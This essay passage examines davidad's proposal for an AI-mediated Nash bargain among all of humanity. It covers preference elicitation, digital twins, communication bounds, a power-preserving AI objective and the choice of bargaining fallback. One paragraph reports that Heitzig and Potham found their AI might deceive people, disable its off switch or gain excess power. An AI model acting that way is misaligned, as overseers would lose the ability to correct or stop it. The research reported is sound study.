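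Even well-meaning proxies make a lot of mistakes. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies and found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment choices 68 per cent of the time. Predicting how the fisherman would trade river levels against electricity prices is presumably harder.

### People who are out of reach or unwilling

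Many people who are offline can still be reached. IT-Online reports that 97 per cent of people live within range of at least a 3G network, and that 84 per cent of those aged ten and over own a mobile phone, though only 57 per cent do in low-income countries. Interviewers could visit many of the rest, and the cost would depend on how much they need to ask. Relying on identity documents would be a mistake. About 41 per cent of adults without one told the World Bank's surveyors that they could not buy a SIM card, so the same people would be missed both by phone and by an identity check. It would also exclude more women than men in Niger, where men are up to 20 percentage points more likely to have a document.

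Some people will still be missing, perhaps because they are in a war zone or in hiding. The standard entry suits them, provided they can replace it with their own answers when they turn up.

A refuser has heard the question and declined to answer. She might distrust the organisers, object to AI on religious grounds, or hope to be paid for changing her mind. Treating her silence as a no would let her hold up everyone else. Giving her the standard entry avoids this, but the organisers would then be bargaining on her behalf after she told them not to.

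A third option is to guarantee that the policy leaves her no worse off than the fallback, but give her no claim to the gains. This seems the fairest of the three, but the organisers would have to judge how well off she is by an outside measure, such as health or income, because she has not told them what she values.

### People whose rulers would answer for them

Some governments would not let interviewers speak to residents privately, and would offer to fill in the forms themselves. North Korea counted 24 million people at its latest census, in 2008. If its government submitted 24 million identical entries stating the leadership's wishes, the solver would treat them as the preferences of 24 million people who agree. The country might get no more than its population would justify, but the leadership would decide who inside it benefited, and a policy that starved a province could pass as a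 Pareto improvement.

A government can also leave people off the list. In its 2014 census, Myanmar's government refused to record people who identified as Rohingya, and about a million people in Rakhine State went uncounted.

The organisers could reject forms filled in under supervision, assign those residents the standard interests, and give the government one seat. That protects people better than trusting the forms, but outsiders would then decide what North Koreans need. Accepting the government's answers as a national position would be more honest than pretending they came from individuals, but it would turn the bargain back into a negotiation between states.

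### People not yet born

The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that the world's population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. If births continue at the 2026 rate, nearly 8 billion people will be born before then. Giving each of them an equal seat now would mean that people who don't exist yet held almost half of the seats.

There is also a logical difficulty, which Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so they change which people are born. If a dam brings workers to a valley and two of them have a daughter, she would probably never have existed without the dam. The solver must subtract her utility at the fallback point from her utility under the policy, but she has no life at the fallback point to measure.

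A trustee could hold a seat for future people as a group. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since the Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015. The commissioner can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but cannot veto their decisions. A trustee with a full seat would be much more powerful, because they could block any policy they judged worse for future people than the fallback. The other parties would have to trust one official's opinion of what people in 2080 will want.

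Limits in the safety specification would need less guesswork. A rule that the lower town must have clean drinking water protects whoever lives there in 2060, without anyone having to know who they will be. A time limit on the policy helps only with decisions that the next round of bargaining can reverse. If a ten-year policy wipes out the river's fish, people born the year after it ends cannot bring them back by bargaining, so the specification would have to rule out such permanent losses from the start.

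## Recording what each person wants in a form a verifier can use

A seat protects its holder only if the organisers have recorded her wishes correctly. People state their wishes in ordinary language, while a verifier needs a condition that a computer can evaluate for every course of events the world model allows. Suppose a woman in the fishing village below the reservoir tells an interviewer, "My village must keep its river." Her sentence must be translated several times before it can affect the choice of policy, and some translation mistakes are much easier to notice than others.

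### From a sentence to a formal condition

The interviewer first has to find out what a person wants. A woman who lives by a river might care about the fish, the drinking water or the festival held on the bank each spring, and she may never have had to rank them. She may also answer differently if the head of the fishing cooperative is in the room. A second interviewer can catch such mistakes by returning two weeks later, asking the same questions in different words and comparing the answers.

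The options an interviewer offers can also be too narrow. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Lily Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people, in representative samples from five countries, which of several AI answers they preferred. People's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models, so people choosing among one model's usual answers often couldn't express what they wanted. The villager would have the same problem if she wanted no dam and an interviewer only let her choose among five dams of different heights.

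The next task is to find something measurable that stands for the river. *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* (2023), by Turan, Collins and colleagues, including davidad, describes a simple procedure in which the system asks which features of the decision a person cares about, then proposes a measure for each. It might suggest the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, for fairness, and the daily flow at the village gauge for the river.

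That measure can stay at a good level while the thing she cares about disappears, and davidad's adversarial elicitors look for this kind of loophole. One of them might show her a future in which the water company delivers the agreed flow through a fenced concrete channel. She says that this isn't her river any more, so the elicitor adds conditions about fish and access to the bank and searches again. The search can only catch futures that she recognises as bad when she sees them. It may miss one in which a poison slowly builds up in the sediment for thirty years, because the river may still look lovely on the screen.

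Then somebody has to write the condition down. In the scheme that Kolly and Segerie describe, a *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, and each recorded wish is a function that tells the system which trajectories are desirable. Write qₜ for the average flow on day t, in cubic metres per second, and T for the last day of the policy's term. Part of her wish might become:

qₜ ≥ 4 for every day t from 1 to T

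A small error in the formula can change its meaning completely. If "every day" becomes "on average", the formula allows the river to run dry in August if it floods in March. Even the correct version lets the operator empty the river on day T + 1. A second language model that has never seen her words could translate the formula back into her language, and she could compare the result with what she said. But davidad warns that language models are often untruthful, and that reading their output can't replace understanding the formal statement. So a person who can read the formula would have to check it too.

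The word "must" also needs a number, because the verifier certifies only a range of probabilities, such as 0.97 to 0.99. If the elicitor takes "must" literally and requires a probability of 1, no policy will pass, not even one that leaves the river alone, because there could still be a drought. The organisers would notice that mistake at once. But if the elicitor enters 0.9 for someone who would never knowingly accept a one-in-ten chance of losing her river, the software will run normally and give no warning.

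### From a condition to a score

A bargaining solver also needs a measure of how strongly she prefers one acceptable policy to another. Suppose she rates a healthy river at 10 and a dry one at 0. To rate a river that runs thin every summer, the elicitor offers her gambles. If she is indifferent between a thin river for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a healthy river and a 40 per cent chance of a dry one, the thin river gets a 6.

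Her score for a policy is then the average over what might happen. The figures below are invented.

| Policy | Healthy | Thin | Dry | Score if "thin" is 6 | Score if "thin" is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 8.0 | 9.0 |

An error of two points in one answer reverses her ranking. Few people think about their lives in terms of gambles, and their answers are often erratic, but an elicitor can ask several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. It matters more whether the organisers enter her "must" as a limit or only as a score. A limit of 5 per cent on the chance of a dry river rules out policy A, whatever number she gave for a thin river.

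Turan and colleagues suggest a shortcut for early prototypes, in which people judge the possible decisions directly, without a world model to predict the consequences. The system starts by giving each feature equal weight and shows a range of outcomes on a line from worst to best. The person then moves sliders until the order looks right. Adding up weighted features assumes that a high score on one can always make up for a low score on another. If the villager gives half the weight to the river and half to income, a dry river with the highest possible compensation scores 5 out of 10. She would probably notice this problem, because the examples have to include the best outcome for each feature, and the best outcome for her income may well leave the river dry.

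### When the model changes under a recorded wish

A correctly recorded wish can become wrong even if nobody edits it. Suppose the modellers improve their map of the river and move the point they call "village gauge" upstream of the village, above the intake for the farms. Her formula still runs without an error message, but it now protects a different stretch of water.

davidad's version-control system for preferences could find such silent failures with regression tests, like those used in software. The organisers would keep every future the villager has already judged, rerun the formula on all of them after each update, and go back to her if it now accepts one she rejected. This could take many visits, because an update to a concept that one entry in a thousand relies on would affect 8.3 million people.

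So much can go wrong in translating what people want into a formal specification that it is fair to ask why anyone would want one. A commenter on davidad's post objects that people don't have one in their heads and are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. The commenter suggests that people could look at plans instead and say which ones they like. davidad replies that these informal judgements are also inconsistent, between people, within one person, and between scenarios that should be equivalent, whereas a formal property could at least reliably limit some of the worst outcomes. He hopes the right concepts will turn out to be compact, and he points to Google's codebase, where he says at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines.

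That comparison is encouraging for the world model and the safety limits, which everyone shares, but less so for personal wishes. Even at twenty lines each, 8.3 billion entries would total 166 billion lines, and very little of the reviewers' work on one person's entry would carry over to the next.

Other researchers would infer what people want from what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. davidad prefers dialogue about a model that people can inspect, largely because he thinks a stopgap system needs to learn only a small part of human values. Dialogue is probably the better choice for the villager, because an observer who watched her sell fish every morning might wrongly conclude that she would happily give up the river for a better income.

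### The price of asking everyone

None of the proposals includes a budget. Interviewing 8.3 billion people for half an hour each would take about 4.2 billion hours, a year's work for 2.1 million interviewers at 2,000 hours each. At an assumed $10 an hour, including travel and training, that would cost $42 billion, or $5 a person.

A machine could hold the same conversation for about one cent a person. If each interview takes 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, interviewing everyone in the world would take 83 trillion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost $83 million. A system that rereads the conversation before every question would use several times as many tokens, but even ten times as many would cost $830 million. The people answering would still have to spend 4.2 billion hours in total.

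There is good evidence that machines can conduct interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 per cent more job offers, and 78 per cent of those given a choice picked the AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 People Want from AI* (2026) draws on machine interviews with users of its Claude models in 159 countries and 70 languages.

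Both groups were unusually easy to interview. The applicants wanted a job, and the Claude users already had a device, an internet connection and some willingness to talk to a chatbot. They also amount to about one person in 100,000 worldwide. People speak roughly 7,000 languages, and language models handle most of them badly or not at all. Somebody has to bring a phone to each of the 2 billion people who are offline, so travel is again the main cost of reaching them.

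Trust could be harder to earn. A villager who thinks the government will read her answers may praise the dam even if she opposes it, and a cheaper model would not change that. The organisers would have to persuade people that the recordings are safe, probably through local groups people already know, which takes time.

Checking entries, like interviewing by hand, takes a lot of human time. If three people each spent ten minutes on every entry, a modest version of Google's practice, the total would again be 4.2 billion hours. Checking a random sample would take far less time and would show how often the elicitors make mistakes. But if 1 per cent of entries contained a serious error, 83 million people would have their wishes recorded wrongly, and most of them would not be in the sample.

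### Models that guess what people would say

Interviews take a lot of people's time, so organisers might be tempted to ask a few questions and let a model predict the rest. Current interest in such models dates from a 2024 experiment in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then predicted how each person would answer questions from a long-running American survey, and scored 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this score is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, though many have read it as the share of answers the model got right. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers two weeks later, a score of 85 per cent means that the model matched 68 per cent of their answers. Models given only demographic facts scored about 70 per cent on the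 same scale, so the two-hour interview added roughly 15 points.

A harder test produced much weaker results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions, which took about 145 minutes to collect. They then ran 19 new preregistered studies with 1,784 Americans and their twins. The studies covered 164 outcomes, from sharing misinformation to attitudes towards hiring algorithms.

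They measured accuracy by the distance between the two answers. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin scored 0.833. The averages were very close together:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
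| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Twins given only a person's age, income, politics and so on were almost as accurate as twins built from hours of questions. The extra detail did help the twins tell people apart, but the correlation was still only 0.20, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.23.

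Twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for those whose political views or religious attendance were far from the middle. In the bargain, these would often be the people interviewers find hardest to reach.

The twins' answers also varied less than the real ones for 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were more favorable to technology than the answers of the people the twins stood for, showing more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and less concern about online targeting. A solver that used these twins would find fewer objections to any policy, and fewer still to one that an AI carries out. It could then certify a policy as a Pareto improvement even though many real people would reject it.

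Predictions for whole groups are more useful. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that needs no interviews or individual records and can run on a laptop. In 400 comparisons between groups, taken from kinds of survey in its training data, the model predicted the direction of the difference correctly 84.3 per cent of the time. Two systems that run on a provider's servers scored 82.9 and 80.9 per cent. On new questions, the model did somewhat worse than the other two. About 4.7 per cent of its predicted answers would have had to move to another option to match the real distribution, compared with 3.7 and 3.3 per cent of theirs.

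A city council could use results like these to predict which districts will oppose a dam. But a Pareto improvement has to hold for each person, and a forecast that 30 per cent of the village will object does not identify who will. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a research agenda for this field, recommends reporting accuracy separately for individuals and groups. It also notes that most of the successful tests used fixed questions in structured settings. When simulated people respond to each other, as they would in a negotiation, their errors can compound.

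Even for groups, a small sample of real people can be as accurate as the twins. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' average answer was about as far from the truth as the average answer of ten randomly chosen people.

*S²-MAS* (2026) offers 500 million simulated people, or personas, built from household survey data. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) uses personas to judge Canada's national AI strategy from the standpoint of adults with different levels of skill. It also lists the method's known weaknesses, including that models tend to understate the differences within the groups they imitate. Such simulations can help a government find problems in a draft before it consults anyone. But personas have no stake in the outcome, and a solver that gave them seats would be working out a bargain among invented people.

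The twins could still help with interviews by predicting a person's answers in advance. The interviewer could then spend the half hour on the questions where a wrong prediction would change the result, and the person would confirm or correct the other predictions. That seems better than using the predictions to represent people who have never seen them.

### Whether billions of people have to agree

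*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much communication many agents, both people and AI systems, need to agree on many tasks. It proves a result that seems at first to rule out the whole exercise.

There are N agents and M tasks. Each task has a set of possible states of the world and a function that scores every state between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is the real one, then exchange messages and update their beliefs. They have agreed when, for every task, any two agents' expected scores are within a small distance ε of each other with high probability. To make agreement as easy as possible, Nayebi assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and never lie.

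Even so, he proves that for some tasks and starting beliefs, any method of communication needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

The square arises because every pair of agents must agree. He proves larger bounds for broad classes of realistic methods. These bounds also grow with the distance between the agents' starting beliefs and, in one case, with the number of possible states. He also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, but the guaranteed limit on the number of messages includes an N⁷ term. For 8.3 billion people, that term is around 10⁶⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

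Even the lower bound is impractical at that scale. For a single task and a precision of 0.01, it comes to about 4.6 × 10²⁰ bits, or 6.9 gigabytes per person, if the constant of proportionality is 1, an assumption that is not part of the theorem. Christophe Coupé and colleagues found in 2019 that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits a second on average. At that rate, everyone on Earth would have to talk without a break for 45 years to convey the information needed for that one task.

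A bargain does not need this kind of agreement. The villager can still think the dam is a terrible idea while the city thinks it is a good one, because the solver only needs both views as input. If each person submits one score with a precision of 0.01, the whole world's answers to one question take up 6.9 gigabytes, which is as much as each participant would have to communicate under Nayebi's bound. The amount of preference data grows in proportion to the number of people, N, so his theorem does not show that a bargain among billions is impossible.

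The bound matters more for the parts of the system that everyone has to share. People with conflicting beliefs about how the river works would have to agree on a world model, or at least a set of models, and on common safety limits. davidad's design reduces that burden by letting people defer to others and record where they disagree, so perhaps fifty reviewers would need to agree closely, and N² would be only 2,500. The bound also grows with M, and Nayebi concludes that designers should look for a short list of objectives on which people can reach consensus. That fits the plan to put a few prohibitions in the specification and leave the rest to bargaining.

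Nayebi also shows that when agents with limited computing power learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, they can miss a dangerous state that comes up very rarely. In the worst case, the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the number of states. Elicitation has the same weakness, because the villager can judge perhaps fifty futures before she loses patience, and the one she would hate most may not be among them. Even a verifier that checks a policy against every state in the model can't check the recorded wish against everything she would have said. Nayebi recommends searching deliberately for the dangerous cases, which is what the adversarial elicitors do.

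### Counting options instead of recording wishes

An AI may be able to protect people without learning their goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI that tries to preserve and increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have. Heitzig and Potham argue that people's actual goals change and that nobody can identify them with certainty from behaviour, so their AI forms no beliefs about which goals a person holds.

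It starts from a wide set of possible goals for each person, where a goal is an event that the person might want to bring about. For every goal it uses the world model to estimate the probability p that the person would succeed if she tried, allowing for her limited information, her mistakes and what other people do. Her total is

X = the sum of p^ζ over all possible goals

and her power, in bits, is log₂ X. If she can choose freely among eight certain outcomes, X is 8 and her power is 3 bits. Setting ζ above 1 rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, two certain options give X = 2, while four options that each work half the time give only X = 1.

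The AI then combines everyone's totals. With the settings Heitzig and Potham prefer, it tries to minimize the sum of 1/X over all people, now and in the future. Since 1/X rises steeply when X is small, people with few options count for more. Suppose the villager can live by fishing or by farming, so her X is 2. If she loses the river, her X falls to 1 and her term in the sum rises from 0.5 to 1. No gain to any one other person with at least two options can make up for that, because that person's term can only fall by less than 0.5.

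This protection weakens as the population grows. When a city resident goes from eight options to nine, the sum falls by 1/72, so thirty-seven residents who each gain one option outweigh the villager's loss of one of her two. In a region of a million people, let alone a world of 8.3 billion, a project that ruins the village and slightly improves everyone else's choices would pass easily, even though it would not be a Pareto improvement.

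In a small experiment by Heitzig and Potham, a robot and a simulated human shared a grid with a locked door. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and step aside. This shows that helpful behaviour can come from the objective alone, but the experiment had only one human, so it couldn't test how the system divides power between people.

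They report that their analysis turned up unwelcome behaviour. The AI might leave people with false beliefs about each other if that made them more effective overall. It might disable its off switch when it judged itself very useful, or gain more power than the people it was helping. They call for independent attempts to break the approach and for tests with real people in large environments.

The method would avoid most of the cost of interviews. It also scores everyone on a common scale, whereas the bargain uses private utility scales. But it still needs a model of how people think and which social norms they follow, and that model could be wrong. It also treats the river as one option among many. If the villager lost the fishing but could choose among three jobs in the city, her X would rise from 2 to 4, and the AI would count her as better off.

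That makes it a poor replacement for her own testimony, but a reasonable default for people no interviewer has reached. The record for the shepherd at his spring could start with an entry that protects his range of choices, which requires fewer guesses about him than a list of standard needs.

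## Setting the terms of the bargain

Once the organisers have each person's score for each policy, they need a rule for choosing a policy and a fallback if the parties fail to agree. In davidad's proposal, the rule is the Nash bargaining solution and the fallback is a lottery over who gets to choose. The simplest version of that lottery can end disastrously, and davidad has since narrowed it.

### Multiplying the gains

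Write uᵢ for person i's expected score under a policy and dᵢ for the same person's score at the fallback point. Among the policies that leave nobody below their fallback, the Nash solution maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (u_N − d_N)

A lottery between policies counts as a policy too, so "C with an 80 per cent chance, otherwise D" could win.

The rule comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), in which Bill and Jack swap belongings without money. If they don't agree, each keeps what he has.

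| Object | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

In the winning trade, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4. Their total gain would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56, because Jack would lose a fifth of his gain while Bill's grew by only a sixth.

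Nash did not simply assume that multiplying was fair. He started from conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and proved that only the product meets them all. He built one of them, freedom from scale, into his account of utility. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, lists all four explicitly:

- *Efficiency*: the rule never picks an outcome if both parties would prefer another available one.
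- *Symmetry*: if the two parties' positions are interchangeable, they get equal scores.
- *Freedom from scale*: if one party multiplies all their scores by the same positive number, the choice stays the same.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some of the options that the rule did not pick become unavailable, the choice stays the same.

The proof starts by rescaling both parties' scores so that the outcome with the largest product gives each of them a gain of 1. No available outcome can then have gains totaling more than 2, because some lottery between that outcome and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All the outcomes therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetrical between the parties and has one edge along the line where the gains total 2. If everything in the square were available, symmetry and efficiency would force the choice of (1, 1). By independence, removing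 the unavailable outcomes doesn't change this choice, and freedom from scale lets us undo the rescaling.

Roth showed that the efficiency condition can be replaced with the weaker requirement that every party gain something. He also pointed out that his result holds for more than two parties, which matters for a bargain among billions of people.

### Why nobody has to compare strengths of feeling

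If Jack multiplies all his numbers by ten, every trade's product also rises tenfold, so the same trade wins. A rule that added up the gains would then give Jack every object except perhaps the pen, which both would score at 10. To use addition fairly, the organisers would have to know whether a point means as much to Jack as to Bill. Multiplying avoids that question, which is a great advantage when 8.3 billion people each use their own scale.

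The drawback is that the rule can't take need into account. Suppose a city resident gains slightly better water pressure and a villager gains her first clean tap. If a change of policy doubles the resident's gain and halves the villager's, the product of their gains is unchanged. The rule therefore ranks the two policies equally, though an observer using davidad's "depersonalized well-being perspective" would not.

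Cautious people also tend to do badly. The scores come from choices between gambles, so they reflect attitudes to risk. Suppose two people are dividing 60 units of water, and neither gets any if they fail to agree. One values every unit equally. The other cares much more about having some water than about having a lot, and her score is the square root of her share. The product of their scores is largest when she gets 20 units and he gets 40. A poor household that can't survive one bad year has good reason to be cautious, and this rule would give it less because of its caution.

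### A rival based on equal fractions

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the condition people most often question. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four conditions also leads to a unique solution for two people. Under their rule, each party gets the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing the other below the fallback, and that fraction is as large as possible.

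Suppose a city and a farm divide 60 units of water, get nothing if they fail to agree, and value equally every unit they can use. If the farm can use all 60, Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule both give them 30 each. Now suppose the farm can use only 30, the capacity of its pond. Nash's rule still gives them 30 each, because the farm has lost only options that the rule had not picked. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives the farm 20 and the city 40, so each gets two-thirds of the most it could use.

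That looks hard on the farm, but Nash's rule can make a party worse off when its opportunities improve. Suppose a city and a farm can choose between a policy worth 100 to the city and 0 to the farm, one worth 0 to the city and 100 to the farm, and a compromise worth 75 to each. Their fallback is zero, so Nash's rule picks the compromise. If an engineer then finds a policy worth 100 to the city and 70 to the farm, Nash's rule switches to it, because the product of the scores rises from 5,625 to 7,000. The farm loses 5 points, even though every earlier option is still available and, for any score the city might insist on, the farm could now get at least as much as before. Under equal fractions, both would rise to about 77.

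The equal-fractions rule has a more serious defect for a large population. Suppose the city and the farm want opposite policies, while a fishery gains its full 100 points from either. A coin toss gives the city and the farm an average of 50 each and the fishery 100. Holding everyone to the same fraction would cut the fishery to 50 and help nobody. Billions of parties would produce many cases like this, so Nash's rule seems the better starting point.

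### Which compromises people choose

A rule for everyone should also seem fair to people who have never heard of it. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested this by asking American adults to advise an imaginary health department. Each scenario had three groups of equal size and three proposals, which reduced waiting times, travel times or costs, or added years of life. Participants picked the "best compromise".

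In one scenario, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding the amounts favours proposal two, while multiplying them favours proposal three. The two rules disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios when every amount was 1, 51 or 101, but about 17 per cent of the time when the amounts could be any whole number from 1 to 101.

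Moore and colleagues ran four versions of the test, with 102 participants in each. One version showed only the numbers, and the others added a chart of areas, a chart of volumes, or both. Each version collected 216 answers in cases where the rules disagreed. Participants chose the Nash option in 54 per cent of these answers with no chart and in 76 per cent with the area chart, even though the area chart displays the sum and so should have pushed people towards adding. They chose the option favoured by the sum in only 11 to 18 per cent, well below the third that guessing would produce. Participants also preferred the Nash option to those favoured by two other rules, one that helps the worst-off group as much as possible and one that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum.

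This is good evidence that most Americans would not find the Nash solution strange, but the test was easy. Every proposal made every group better off, and dollars and days are easy to compare between people, unlike the scores in the real bargain. The word "compromise" may have steered people towards the middle option. Some participants also struggled with the numbers. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42 per cent of those without a chart picked it.

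The study also kept the fallback fixed. Suppose that without an agreement, the cost of a visit would rise by $50 for everyone. Measured from that lower point, proposal two's gains are 51, 151 and 151, and proposal three's are 101 each. The products of these gains are 1,162,851 and 1,030,301, so the Nash solution switches to proposal two, even though everyone values the three proposals as before.

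### A fallback drawn by lot

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) explain in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that the choice of fallback matters partly because it strengthens the parties who have little to gain from agreeing. They treat rival moral theories as if they were people bargaining. No real event would follow a breakdown in these talks, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have to choose a fallback. They consider three: the worst available outcome for each party, the result of doing nothing, and the *random dictator point*, where a lottery picks one party and that party's favourite option goes ahead.

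In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, davidad chose the random dictator lottery for problem 13 because he thought a Nash solution measured from it "balances fairness and Pareto-optimality". Everyone has the same chance of winning the lottery, however rich or poor they are. A rich country that could easily walk away from the talks would get no extra bargaining power from its wealth.

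In the simplest case, two people disagree about two options, each scores their favourite at 1 and the other at 0, and the fallback is worth 0 to both. The Nash solution is then a coin toss, which is also the result of choosing a dictator at random. Now add a third option that both score at 0.7. The coin toss gives them 0.5 each on average, so the third option is better for both and the Nash solution picks it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also use a version with unequal weights, in which each party's gain is raised to a power. That version still picks the compromise as long as neither party has more than 70 per cent of the weight.

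The lottery isn't always well defined, because a party may have several equally good favourites. A shepherd who cares only about his spring might be indifferent among a thousand policies that leave it alone, but the one the organisers enter as his choice affects the fallback for everybody else. The organisers would need a rule for ties, such as choosing at random among his favourites.

### Four people and four policies

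A dictator's favourite policy may be terrible for everyone else. Suppose four people score four policies. One person, F, has a *hostile preference*, meaning a wish for others to be worse off for its own sake, and policy D satisfies it.

| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| D | −100 | −100 | −100 | 10 |
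| No AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the dictator can choose anything, person 1 picks A, person 2 picks B, person 3 picks C and F picks D. Each has a one-in-four chance of being drawn, so person 1's fallback is (10 + 2 + 7 − 100) / 4 = −20.25. The full fallback point is (−20.25, −20.25, −23.25, 2.75).

The solver must now give F at least 2.75. Policy C gives F only 1, so the solver has to mix in some chance of D. If p is the probability of D and C happens otherwise, the gains over the fallback are:

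- Persons 1 and 2: 27.25 − 107p each
- Person 3: 28.25 − 105p
- F: 9p − 1.75

F gains only if p is above 19.4 per cent, and the product of all four gains is largest at about 21 per cent. The solution is therefore a lottery with roughly a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. Persons 1 and 2 have expected scores of about −15.5 each, and person 3 about −17.1. All three would be far better off without the AI, but the result still counts as a gain for them because a random dictator would be even worse.

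After Thomas Cederborg raised this kind of problem, davidad clarified in May 2024 that the fallback lets the dictator choose only among Pareto improvements. A policy counts as a Pareto improvement only if it leaves nobody worse off than they would be with no superintelligence.

This rules out D. Policies A, B and C all pass, since F is no worse off under A or B than without the AI. Person 1 still picks A and person 2 picks B, but person 3 and F now both pick C. The new fallback is (6.5, 6.5, 3, 0.5), and C improves on it by (0.5, 0.5, 2, 0.5). Some lotteries that add a small chance of A or B to C also leave all four people above the fallback. But C alone has the largest product of gains, so it is chosen, and F gains nothing from wanting the others to suffer.

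The clarification is a big improvement, but it gives each person a veto. If F resents any policy that helps the others, and so scores A, B and C at −1, no policy qualifies. A lottery doesn't help either, because F would accept only one with at least a 1 in 11 chance of D, and person 3 would tolerate at most 1 in 21. The world would then go on without the AI, and critics think a few real people like F could force that outcome.

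The no-superintelligence baseline also protects existing advantages. If a farm holds a generous water right from a century ago, a policy that reduces that right fails the test unless it compensates the farm, even if a thousand households short of water would gain.

With a bleak baseline, by contrast, almost any policy counts as an improvement. davidad's plan is meant to prevent catastrophes from badly built AI, so the baseline could include a real chance of one. Suppose the villager below the reservoir scores her present life at 10 and death at 0, and the modellers put her chance of dying in such a catastrophe at 20 per cent. Her baseline is then 8. A policy that removes the danger but reduces her life to 8.5 counts as an improvement, although the only change she'll see is a lower river. Whether a policy passes can therefore depend heavily on a forecast of what would happen without the AI,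 and a party that wants the AI deployed has a reason to make that forecast gloomy.

### Better off on average

Even a well-meant policy cannot leave everyone better off. Suppose the AI changes the reservoir's timetable. Farm lorries then travel at different hours, and one kills a cyclist who would otherwise have lived, while another cyclist, whom a lorry would have killed under the old timetable, survives. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.2 million people die on the roads each year. If a policy slightly changed the timing of everyone's day without making the roads any more dangerous, most of the victims over a year would probably be different people, nearly all of whom would have lived under the baseline.

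"Nobody worse off" must therefore refer to each person's prospects before the policy begins. If the new timetable leaves every cyclist's risk the same, no cyclist is worse off in expectation, even though one who would have lived will die. The safety guarantee has the same limit, because it only bounds the probability of harm.

But judging by averages creates a loophole. Suppose a dam must flood one of ten villages. The flooded village loses 10 points and each of the others gains 3. If the organisers name the village in advance, its people are worse off and the dam fails the test. If they draw lots after the test, every village has a nine-in-ten chance of gaining 3 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 10, for an average gain of 1.7. The dam now passes, although it will destroy a village either way. Some people would call the draw fair, but that may not comfort the villagers who lose their homes.

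The same loophole lets policy D back in. A lottery with a 1 in 21 chance of D, and C otherwise, gives persons 1 and 2 about 1.9 each and person 3 exactly zero. On average nobody is worse off than without the AI, so F could choose that lottery as dictator. The final solution in this example is still C, because the others' fallbacks remain fairly high, but different scores could change that. Testing each policy separately before allowing lotteries would help, but a single policy can also contain a gamble. A limit on the probability of severe harm is more reliable, and Dalrymple's limit of 1 in 10,000 would exclude this lottery.

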